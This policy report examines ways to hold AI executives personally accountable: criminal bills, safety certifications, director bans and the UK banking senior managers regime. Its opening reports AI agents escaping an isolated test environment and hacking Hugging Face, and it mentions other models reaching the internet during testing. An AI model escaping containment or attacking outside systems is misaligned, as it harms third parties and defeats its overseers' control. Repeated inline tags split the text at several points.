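In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the agents had escaped a supposedly isolated testing environment, and that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents carried out the attack. OpenAI did not know about the attack at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*.

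A new criminal law can't apply to past conduct. If the same thing happened at another developer after the bill passed, that company would be both the developer and the operator, because it would have built the agents and run them itself.

The company knowingly ran the agents as their operator, but recklessness would be harder to prove. If its engineers believed that the test environment had no route to the internet, they didn't consciously take the risk of an attack on an outsider. A prosecutor would need evidence such as a message warning that agents had already escaped, followed by a decision to continue.

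As a developer, the company would struggle to deny knowing that the agents could hack, particularly if it had trained them on security tasks. Under this test, it doesn't matter that nobody knew about the attack itself. The two sides would dispute whether the safeguards were reasonable. The company would cite the isolated environment and its monitoring, and the prosecutor would cite the gap through which the agents escaped. With no settled standard for containing AI agents, each side could find credible experts, and the prosecutor would have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

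The hardest element to prove against an individual executive is their own state of mind. Knowledge may be spread across the company, so that one person knew what the agents could do and another knew that the monitoring was weak, but neither necessarily knew enough to be guilty. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent did something unlawful.

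Public incidents should make later cases against executives easier to prove. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached the internet during testing and got into other organisations' systems (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). After these disclosures, an executive who approves a large test without checking its isolation will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

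The prosecutor in the hospital example would have an easier case if the criminals had used the model as an agent. If the head of product read the chief risk officer's memo and released the model without a fix, the prosecutor would have good evidence of knowledge and weak safeguards. The criminals would be guilty too, and the developer could argue that the criminals, not the release, caused the harm.

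### Prison under the Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their bill would punish people for building or releasing prohibited systems, even if the systems caused no harm.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced other AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the ban would cover developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligent systems. After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before deploying them.

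According to Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's penalties would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning a court could permanently dissolve them.

Tom's Guide reports more precisely that the people who could go to prison are certain decision-makers at companies, and individuals unaffiliated with a company, who recklessly violate the law. Obvious examples are a chief executive who orders a prohibited training run and a programmer who, acting alone, releases a prohibited model. A junior engineer who follows the chief executive's orders is probably not a decision-maker. The bill therefore targets senior people more directly than the Hawley-Murphy bill, and it doesn't require proof that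 they intended to break the law.

It is hard to tell what the bill prohibits. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release introducing the bill, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

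A model could qualify under "matches" but not "exceeds", or under "a broad range" but not "most". Suppose a model writes software and proves theorems better than most professionals but often fails at running a small shop for a month. Reasonable experts could disagree about whether it qualifies. They might also disagree before training, when the executive has to decide but nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The recklessness requirement would protect an executive who had good reason to expect a weaker model. But a careful executive might want the department to rule on the plan in advance, which would be much more workable than leaving the question to a jury.

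Neither bill had become law by early November. Sanders and Casar's bill was still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes safety tests, published plans, regular outside evaluation and a power for the Department of Commerce to ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model. The summary mentions no personal penalties. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could limit what states do to executives in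 those areas.

### Signing for safety in California and New York

A legislature can also make someone sign a statement about the company's safety work and punish them if they lie. A jury then doesn't have to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. A federal law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, already does this for financial reports. A chief executive who certifies a report they know is false faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

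California nearly did something similar in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. Under earlier versions, developers would also have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California.

Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, argued that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software. Wiener replied that perjury requires a statement the signer knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He was right about the law, but in August 2024 lawmakers responded to the criticism by removing the perjury provision, leaving only civil penalties for false statements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month anyway, saying it would give the public a "false sense of security".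 California's later law, SB 53, penalises only the company.

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. None of these is a personal penalty, though lawmakers could add one for breaching the standards.

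New York has a working model in cybersecurity regulation. Its Department of Financial Services requires the banks, insurers and other firms it regulates to file a yearly compliance statement. The firm must either certify that it materially complied or acknowledge that it did not and identify what it failed to do. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. The option to admit a failure matters because it gives the signers a lawful alternative to lying when the work is unfinished.

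The office that will administer the RAISE Act belongs to the same department. It might use its power over developers' disclosure statements to require a similar signature from the chief executive and the head of safety. Its authority to do so is uncertain, because the power to decide what information a company files may not include the power to make its chief executive vouch for that information. A federal law like Anthropic's draft might also override the requirement.

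Even without a new penalty, an executive who signs a false statement could be prosecuted, because knowingly filing a false document with a public office is a crime in New York. In practice, the department's cybersecurity cases have mostly ended in penalties on firms. National Securities Corporation, for instance, paid $3 million in 2021 in a case that included a false certification. Requiring a signature might still help, since a chief executive who has to sign is likely to ask what the statement is based on. But the requirement covers only dishonesty, so an executive who truthfully discloses a dangerous plan would face no penalty under it.

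### The dispute over personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants American law to go further. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that AI leaders can personally make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else, while their companies treat fines as an expense. He says that being personally responsible for his own business made him worry about what his testing checklist had left out and make sure that bad news reached him early.

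His old industry is a fair comparison, because dietary supplements fall under the same federal act as Park's warehouse. But his evidence is one successful founder's account of his own conduct. His proposed rule for AI is narrower than *Park*. He would punish leaders who knowingly release seriously dangerous systems, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings or hide problems. He doesn't say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

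The economist Dean Baker is less cautious, arguing in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, that existing criminal law could apply to AI disasters, such as an agent that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes. He doesn't trust the current federal government to regulate AI or prosecute its makers, so he looks to the states. There is some precedent in Illinois, where a court convicted three managers of murder in 1985 after a worker died of cyanide poisoning at their plant. An appeals court overturned the verdicts, but the managers later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

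Baker compares reckless AI development to drunk driving, which the state punishes because it makes an accident much more likely. The comparison supports punishing dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt. But AI executives have no numerical limit to check their conduct against, as drivers do with blood alcohol. Justice Potter Stewart similarly objected in his *Park* dissent that the jury had received no real standard for deciding what made the executive guilty. A law could avoid much of this vagueness by punishing a specific act, such as releasing a model before completing a required assessment, instead of a general failure to be safe.

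Ward Clark, in RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), objects to the principle of Hawley's proposal. He compares blaming a developer for hacking to blaming a carmaker when robbers use its car to get away. This is a good argument when a criminal misuses a model that has sensible safeguards, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, which no human hacker directed.

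Hindsight is a more serious problem for any test based on reasonable safeguards. In an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), participants judged whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought it should, compared with 57% of those who knew that a flood had happened. Jurors who have just heard about a hospital's failed computers might be similarly harsh on an executive whose decision looked sensible at the time. Records made before the release could help honest executives, as could a rule that credits them for following an approved procedure.

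Other opponents worry that companies will become too cautious. In Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), Jack Nicastro criticised two earlier Hawley bills, saying they would make companies spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products and weaken America's lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned against smothering innovation and losing the race to China. Both were discussing regulation or company liability, but a threat of prison could make companies even more cautious.

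How strongly the threat of prison deters an executive depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and half of such disasters lead to the executive's conviction and imprisonment, for a 0.5% chance of prison. If a $2 million bonus depends on the release, an executive who weighs only expected gains and losses will refuse it only if prison would be at least as bad for them as losing $400 million. Executives may fear prison more than this calculation suggests. Still, excessive caution seems more likely under a law that punishes frequent, minor hacking incidents than under one that applies only after a catastrophe.

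Some opponents also predict that talented people will leave. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He wrote after lawmakers had agreed to drop the perjury provision, so prison can't have been his main objection. Wiener answered that moving would not help a company, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. An individual, though, could stay in the industry but refuse a job that involved signing for safety. Companies would then have to pay more to fill that job, or give it to someone with fewer options.

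## Would banning directors work better than fining them?

A personal fine changes a manager's decision only if the manager expects to pay it, but a company can promise to pay any fines to persuade someone to take the job. Most public companies already promise to cover their directors' legal costs and damages as far as the law allows, and buy directors' and officers' insurance for when the company can't pay. A ban from management is harder to pass on, because nobody else can serve it.

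### Who pays when a director loses a case?

Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, counted how often outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. An outside director sits on the board but does not help manage the company. No public record shows who finally pays, so they searched court decisions, news stories and regulators' announcements from 1980 to 2005. They also interviewed senior partners at 24 law firms that sue companies and 67 that mainly defend companies or insurers, and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Sometimes one source thought directors had paid, and another revealed that insurance had covered the payment.

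Researchers found 13 cases in which outside directors paid personally, ten of which involved failures of oversight. By comparison, shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Outside directors paid after a trial only once in the period studied. According to the public account, each of them gave $135,000 to charity as part of the settlement, though the company's former chief executive paid for several who would have struggled to afford it.

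The best-known payments by outside directors followed the huge bankruptcies of WorldCom, where 12 directors paid $24.75 million, and Enron, where ten paid $14.5 million. Black and colleagues think such payments require an unusual combination: an insolvent company, a strong claim that exceeds its insurance, and directors who are both at fault and rich enough to be worth pursuing. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* describes a similar outcome in countries with very different laws, where the company or its insurer nearly always pays. In a companion article, Black and colleagues add that market and political forces have repeatedly restored this protection when something threatened it.

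The study is a limited guide to AI because it mostly concerns damages rather than state fines and excludes the executives who would own risks under the Code of Practice. Executives do sometimes pay, as when the founder of Symbol Technologies, a maker of barcode scanners, paid $4 million in a 2004 settlement. Even an insured penalty may frighten people, since Black and colleagues found that many directors greatly overestimated their risk.

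Lawmakers can forbid companies to pay their executives' fines. The main American law against bribing foreign officials bars a company from paying its employees' fines under that law. British company law stops a company from indemnifying a director against a criminal fine or a regulator's penalty. The company can still buy liability insurance for the director, although courts may refuse to enforce a policy that covers deliberate crime. New Zealand law is stricter on workplace safety and gives insurance against those fines no legal effect. Even with these rules, it is hard to detect a company that reimburses an executive by quietly raising their salary the following year.

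### Up to 15 years under British competition law

The United Kingdom has banned directors for decades, mostly after insolvencies. In 2003 it extended the Company Directors Disqualification Act to breaches of competition law, such as price-fixing. Stephan explains in *Disqualification Orders for Directors Involved in Cartels* that before banning a director, a court must be satisfied that the director's company broke competition law and that the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company.

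When deciding whether to disqualify a director over a competition law breach, the court considers whether the director contributed to the breach, had reasonable grounds to suspect it and did nothing, or should have known about it. The director need not have realised that the conduct was illegal. BCLP's *The CMA ramps up director disqualifications for competition law breaches* (2021) notes that several directors had been banned for breaches they did not contribute to.

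To ban a director, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must apply to a court, which can disqualify the director for up to 15 years. Alternatively, the director can sign an undertaking that has the same legal effect. Herbert Smith Freehills' *CMA director disqualification cases signal greater focus on individual liability* says that offering one may shorten the ban. A banned person who acts as a company director or helps manage a company, even indirectly, without the court's permission commits a crime.

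The authorities first used this power in December 2016. By 2019 the CMA had secured bans on 12 directors in four cases, including nine directors in 2019. It has since banned others, including two former directors of the concrete supplier FP McCann. They accepted bans of 11 and 12 years, the longest at the time according to Freshfields' *The CMA is sending clear warning shots to UK directors*. In May 2023 a former director of a demolition company accepted a seven-year ban.

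Part of the delay came from leniency. The authority does not normally seek a ban against a current director whose company gets a reduced fine for cooperating, and most cartel members want to cooperate once someone has exposed them. Stephan argues that directors can therefore fix prices knowing they can escape a ban later. He would give those who cooperate a shorter ban instead, and reserve full immunity for the first company to confess.

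A similar promise could encourage AI developers to report their own breaches, but it would probably work less well than in cartels, where each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that skipped a risk assessment usually has no accomplice, so it mainly fears a whistleblower or an inspection.

### A ban that ends when the company complies

The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, instead uses a ban to press a company into fixing security problems. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. If a power company has poor defences against hackers, and the authority's warnings and orders have not worked, the authority sets a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company misses it, Article 32(5), reproduced in Advisera's *NIS 2 Chapter 7 Article 32*, gives the authority two further powers. It can suspend a certification or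 authorisation that the company needs, or have another body suspend it. It can also ask the relevant body or court to bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing that company.

The ban lasts only until the company takes the necessary action. It applies to "essential" organisations, broadly the larger ones in the most critical sectors. It does not apply to the second tier of "important" ones (DLA Piper, 2025). Public administration is exempt. Under the directive's recitals, the ban is a last resort because of its severity and its effects on users.

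| | UK competition ban | NIS2 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The company broke competition law and the director is unfit | The organisation missed a deadline to fix a failing |
| Person | Director | Chief executive or legal representative |
| Scope | Any UK company | That organisation |
| Length | Fixed term of up to 15 years | Until the organisation complies |

The UK ban punishes past conduct and keeps the director away from other companies, even if the breach is later fixed. Under NIS2, a chief executive who has neglected security for two years can avoid a ban by complying with an order the day before its deadline. Because executives can wait for the order, the NIS2 ban only weakly deters the original neglect. But it gives them a strong reason to obey the order, particularly at a company that would rather keep paying fines.

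### What businesses told the Office of Fair Trading

In 2007 the accountancy firm Deloitte surveyed 202 UK companies and 234 competition lawyers for the Office of Fair Trading, according to The Lawyer's *OFT chief claims newly found credibility*. Stephan reports how the companies ranked the factors that motivated them to comply:

1. Criminal penalties
2. Disqualification of directors
3. Adverse publicity
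4. Fines
5. Private claims for damages

The lawyers put fines second, ahead of disqualification. Stephan suggests that large companies can absorb fines and treat them as a cost.

Fines appeared more important in a second survey for the Office, London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), which covered more than 500 large companies and 300 smaller ones. The companies considered reputational damage and criminal sanctions the most important drivers of compliance, followed closely by fines. The Office's own interviews also suggested that reputation and fines were the main drivers, and only some businesses mentioned disqualification or other individual sanctions.

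The 2007 result is weaker support for bans than it looks. Companies gave the top two places to disqualification and prison, but nobody had yet been disqualified for a competition breach or imprisoned under the UK's cartel offence. The ranking also compares types of penalty without fixing their size, so it doesn't show whether a manager would fear a one-year ban more than a ruinous corporate fine.

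Answers also change with the question and the sample. *Business Perceptions Survey 2026* (Hinde, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the CMA, asked 540 UK businesses how important five deterrents were. Between 80% and 87% rated each one important, and legal action for damages came first, after coming last in 2007. The 2026 survey also covered consumer law and reached many small firms, so the two results don't directly conflict. Its response rate was 2.25%.

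None of these surveys observed what companies did. Veljanovski (2014) called the survey evidence for the Office's deterrent effect "flawed and not credible". The CMA's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work* (2017) was more positive about deterrence in general, but concluded that existing research could not reliably compare the importance of different tools.

British courts have banned many more directors in insolvency cases, but the evidence from those cases is discouraging. Stephan cites a 1997 study suggesting that bans did not make it much harder for people to find work, and that the threat of a ban had little effect on how directors ran their businesses. Many people thought that a banned director could help run a company with little chance of being caught. The head of a famous AI company would find that harder to hide than the owner of a failed building firm.

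### Both bans in the hospital example

The case for banning AI executives rests largely on analogy with these two fields.

Suppose a law like the British one applied to breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission found that the release in the hospital example broke the Act. A chief executive on the board who had read the chief risk officer's memo would have had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. One who had not read it might still be banned if a competent director would have made sure that such warnings reached them. The head of product owned the risk, but British law allows competition bans only for company directors, and heads of product often are not directors. A legislature copying this model for AI would need to extend it to the executives who own risks under Measure 8.1. Otherwise, the manager who ordered the release could escape a ban even if a director who learned of it afterwards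 received one.

If the ban did cover managers, it could change the calculation of the salaried manager described earlier, who expected to gain $500,000 from an early release despite a 50% chance of losing a $2 million bonus and $1 million in pay. Suppose those same cases also led to a five-year ban that reduced the manager's pay by $400,000 a year, or $2 million in total. The expected result is now a loss:

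(50% × $2 million) − (50% × $3 million) = −$500,000

A manager planning to retire in a year would lose only $400,000 from the ban and would still expect to gain $300,000 from the release. Stephan makes the same point about cartels, where the EU's fines in 2008–2010 came on average more than five years after the cartel ended. He adds that a company can soften a ban with generous severance pay, and so bear part of the cost itself.

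A ban like the one in NIS2 would probably not have prevented the hospital attack. The developer released the model only a week after the chief risk officer's warning, which left too little time for an investigation, an order, a deadline and a court hearing. A ban would be more useful after the attack. If the AI Office ordered the company to repair the safeguards by 1 July and the company refused, the chief executive could be barred from running it until it complied. This might work where a capped fine fails, because a developer that can easily afford the fine may not want to lose its chief executive.

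Some AI executives may already be at risk of a ban. A developer that runs large data centres or sells cloud computing could be an essential organisation under NIS2, but the directive covers the security of its networks, not what its models help users do. In the UK, the CMA has been able to seek bans for breaches of consumer law since April 2025, according to Bristows' *Bitter medicine for Cinven*, so a director whose company misled British consumers about a chatbot's safety might face one. Italy's Criminal Code adds a temporary ban on running companies to some prison sentences for people who abused their position or breached its duties, and this could apply to a conviction under Article 437-bis.

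### What the EU would have to change

A national parliament could introduce a ban on directors under Article 99 of the EU AI Act for breaches involving AI systems. A ban covering the most capable models would require the EU to amend Article 101, which applies only to providers.

The EU treaties probably allow director bans. Stephan, writing about cartels in 2011, identified several possible legal bases, including Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the internal market. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, cites the same article but leaves bans to national authorities and courts. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models directly, so an amendment would have to let it either impose a ban or ask a national court for one. Executives would need a hearing and a right of appeal,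 since a ban restricts their freedom to work.

In a 2006 consultation on company law, 70% of respondents opposed EU legislation on disqualifying directors. Five years later the competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, said that enforcement against companies remained the core principle at EU level. The adoption of NIS2 suggests that lawmakers have since become more willing to restrict individuals, at least in cybersecurity.

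A ban in one EU member state once did little to stop a director from moving to another, because governments had no effective way to share information about bans. A 2019 directive improved this by connecting national records and letting countries refuse to register a director banned in another member state.

### Executives in the United States

Most of the leading developers are American, and a European ban would have limited effect on someone who runs a company from California. The British undertakings typically bar a person from directing any UK company, but they would not remove an American chief executive from the parent company. It could also be difficult to make a case against a director of the parent. Under the 2010 guidance described in WilmerHale's *Let the Punishment Fit the Crime* (2010), that director had to have acted as a director of the subsidiary in practice or controlled its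 directors from behind the scenes, and sitting on the parent's board was not normally enough.

An EU ban could have the same problem. If it applied only to the developer's Irish subsidiary, it might remove a local manager who had no say over the model. If it applied to the American parent, a court in Dublin could not make the parent's board obey.

The EU controls access to its own market, so it could prohibit a provider from selling a model in the Union while a banned person runs the company. The board would then have to choose between keeping its chief executive and keeping its European revenue. The EU could enforce the ban this way without an American court, but a European authority would then have influence over who leads an American company, and the United States government would probably object.

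US federal courts can already bar people who commit certain kinds of securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of companies with publicly registered securities. This power might cover an AI executive who lied to investors about safety, but it would not cover one who honestly told them about a reckless release.

### Can a founder keep control through shares?

Founders can be banned from managing companies. Competition Policy International's *UK* (2019) reports that in 2019 the CMA secured a ban of four years and nine months on Clive Lucking, the founder and chief executive of the Fourfront Group, an office fit-out business. But a ban does not take away a founder's shares. A founder who holds most of the votes can still choose the directors who appoint the next chief executive, and can replace them if they become too independent.

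British law limits how far a banned founder can run a company through others, because it treats anyone whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director". The founder could probably still vote at the annual meeting, but would probably be breaking the ban by telling the new chief executive each week which models to release. A breach is hard to prove because the new chief executive may know what the founder wants without being told.

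A stronger remedy would combine a ban with the loss of voting control. In 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled fraud charges with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator. She paid $500,000, accepted a ten-year ban from leading public companies and gave up her voting control by converting her shares into an ordinary class. Losing control of the company might matter to the founder in the earlier example, who stood to gain $280 million from an early release and would hardly miss a salary.

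### Losing the people who understand the models

Stephan accepts that disqualification can remove capable managers whose expertise an industry values. In AI, this could also make products less safe. A head of research may know better than anyone why a model behaves oddly or which safeguards have failed before. If a ban takes effect during an incident, a successor has to learn this while the model is still in use. The successor may also be no more careful, because the company's bonuses and competitors stay the same.

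Staff may follow a popular leader who is forced out. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. A legal ban would be harder to reverse than a board's decision, but it would not stop researchers from moving with their leader to a country where the ban had no effect.

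This is a reason to design the ban narrowly. If the law barred people only from management, a disqualified head of research could still work as a scientist but not decide what the company releases. Courts can also make exceptions. In the Fourfront case, a court let two of the disqualified directors keep some of their directorships under strict conditions. A court could similarly let a disqualified AI executive help with a handover or an urgent repair under independent supervision.

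Too many exceptions would weaken the ban, particularly if every founder could claim to be indispensable. A company that really can't operate a dangerous model safely without one person has a serious weakness, and the AI Office would have good reason to ask about it before anyone considered a ban.

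## Have personal accountability rules changed conduct in banking?

Under British law, each bank must name a senior person responsible for each of its main areas of risk, and a regulator can fine or ban that person for neglecting it.

The rules grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is responsible for how firms treat customers and markets.

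### From approval to penalty

Before a bank appoints a chief executive, a head of operations or the chair of its risk committee, it must check that the candidate is honest, competent and financially sound, and then ask the regulators for approval. According to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), firms made 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, but firms withdrew 98 that year, some presumably because a refusal looked likely.

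The bank must also file a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together. It must assign each responsibility on a fixed list, such as whistleblowing or outsourcing, to someone. This is stricter than Measure 8.1 of the Code of Practice for AI developers, under which a job title would probably be enough.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under control and follows the rules. If they delegate, they must choose a suitable person and supervise them. Since May 2016 there has also been a statutory "duty of responsibility". To punish someone under it, the regulator must show that:

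1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the person was the senior manager responsible for that area at the time;
3. the person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

In its guidance, the FCA tells staff to judge a manager by what was reasonable at the time. This partly answers the worry that juries would judge AI executives too harshly after a disaster, though hindsight can bias regulators too.

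In 2013 Parliament passed a law that put the burden of proof on senior managers. After a breach in their area, they would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Supporters thought this was fair because managers know best what they did. Opponents thought it was unjust to presume guilt, and expected managers to spend their time building a defence. The Treasury dropped the plan in October 2015, before it took effect. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the PRA, said the change made little difference to the substance. He was probably right about banks that keep good records, since the regulator can demand them. But without records, the regulator may now lose a case that the manager would have lost under the original rule.

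The regulators can impose a fine with no statutory maximum, publish a censure, restrict or suspend the manager's approval, or ban the manager from financial services. The ban resembles disqualification under competition law but needs no court order. A senior manager can be imprisoned only under a separate offence, which applies when their reckless decision causes a bank to fail. The maximum sentence is seven years, and nobody has yet been convicted.

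### TSB's computer migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, rented its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) on Abarca describes what went wrong.

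TSB planned to move most of its services in a single event in November 2017. When the work fell behind, it announced a new date in early 2018, almost a month before the board approved a new plan. The work soon fell behind again, and TSB departed from some of its testing plans to stay on schedule. A few services that had already moved were having problems.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Its letter relied partly on confirmations from its own suppliers, which it had not passed to TSB. All but one of these confirmations had caveats about outstanding work. On 17 April Abarca gave TSB's board a written attestation that included one paragraph about SABIS. He told the board he was satisfied that SABIS's confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

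TSB went ahead that weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not resolve it until December.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* (2023). In April 2023, five years after the migration, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620.

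The PRA found that Abarca's conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. He failed to make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems, to obtain enough evidence that SABIS and its suppliers were ready, and to question SABIS's letter properly before vouching for it to the board. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and it accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the first date.

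The case therefore shows that a regulator can punish an executive for carelessness about a technical risk, but not how far a manager is responsible for other people's mistakes. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a law firm's note, points out that the PRA criticised the assurance Abarca himself gave and left open whether managers could be liable for their staff's failings. The regulators have announced no fine on Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time.

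The fine was also small, at between five and six weeks' pay. The PRA started with 15% of Abarca's yearly income of about £777,000 and took off 30% because he settled. A fine of 15% of income would not deter the salaried AI manager described earlier, who expected to gain $500,000 from an early release. If that manager earned $3 million a year, the fine would be $450,000, and with a 50% chance of paying it they would still expect to gain $275,000. The FCA's scale goes up to 40% of income for the most serious breaches. At that rate the fine would be $1.2 million, and at the same odds the manager would expect to lose $100,000.

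### What the PRA's evaluation measured

The PRA's 2020 evaluation is the most detailed official assessment. The PRA looked at regulatory data, surveyed its own supervisors and interviewed practitioners. In early 2020 it sent a voluntary questionnaire to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. One part went to the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime, and another to the department that did the work.

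Some 94% of the senior managers and 96% of the departments said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. A smaller share of senior managers, 83%, reported a positive change in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues. Almost all firms said that handovers between senior staff had improved. This is encouraging for AI developers, since a risk can get lost between the heads of research and product. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

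Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This is a fairly minor weakness, because the PRA chose a cross-section of firms and most of them replied. A more serious weakness is that the PRA asked people it supervises, who were responsible for making its reform work, whether the reform had worked. The PRA acknowledged this difficulty and advised caution.

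The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, surveyed ordinary employees, so its evidence is a little more independent. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group, and more firms took part in 2019 than in 2016.

Records of what firms did are weaker evidence that conduct changed. Firms must notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior manager positions. This may be because senior managers behaved well, or because firms preferred a quiet departure to a formal warning. Firms cut pay after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not show that the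 regime had added to the effect of older rules on bonuses.

A stronger study would compare misconduct or risk-taking before and after 2016 at banks under the regime and at similar firms outside it. The PRA did not attempt this. It would be difficult because all British banks joined the regime on the same day, and insurers, the obvious comparison, were under a similar interim regime until 2018. New rules on pay and capital were also changing banks' behaviour in the same years.

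Much better causal evidence comes from nineteenth-century America. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. State laws had begun to protect a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed, depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

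This is good evidence that personal exposure makes bankers more careful. It is weaker evidence that the British regime does, because those bankers stood to lose household wealth when a bank collapsed, whereas Abarca lost a few weeks' pay.

### How many senior managers have regulators punished?

By November 2026, at least seven cases against six senior managers had ended in a penalty under the regime, a small number for ten years of enforcement across thousands of firms.

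| Year | Senior manager | Failing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jes Staley, Barclays | Tried to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 |
| 2023 | Carlos Abarca, TSB | Inadequate oversight of a supplier | £81,620 |
| 2024 | Kristo Käärmann, Wise | Did not tell the FCA about a tax penalty | £350,000 |
| 2025 | Iain Hunter, Wyelands Bank | Weak controls at the bank | £118,808 |
| 2025 | Jes Staley, Barclays | Let the bank mislead the FCA about his ties to Jeffrey Epstein | About £1.1 million and a ban |
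| 2026 | Jeffrey Dawkins, Vector Wealth | Acted as a front for a disqualified director | £269,333 and a ban |
| 2026 | Kadi Kanizi, Vector Wealth | Did not ensure that investors received proper risk warnings | £20,000 and a ban |

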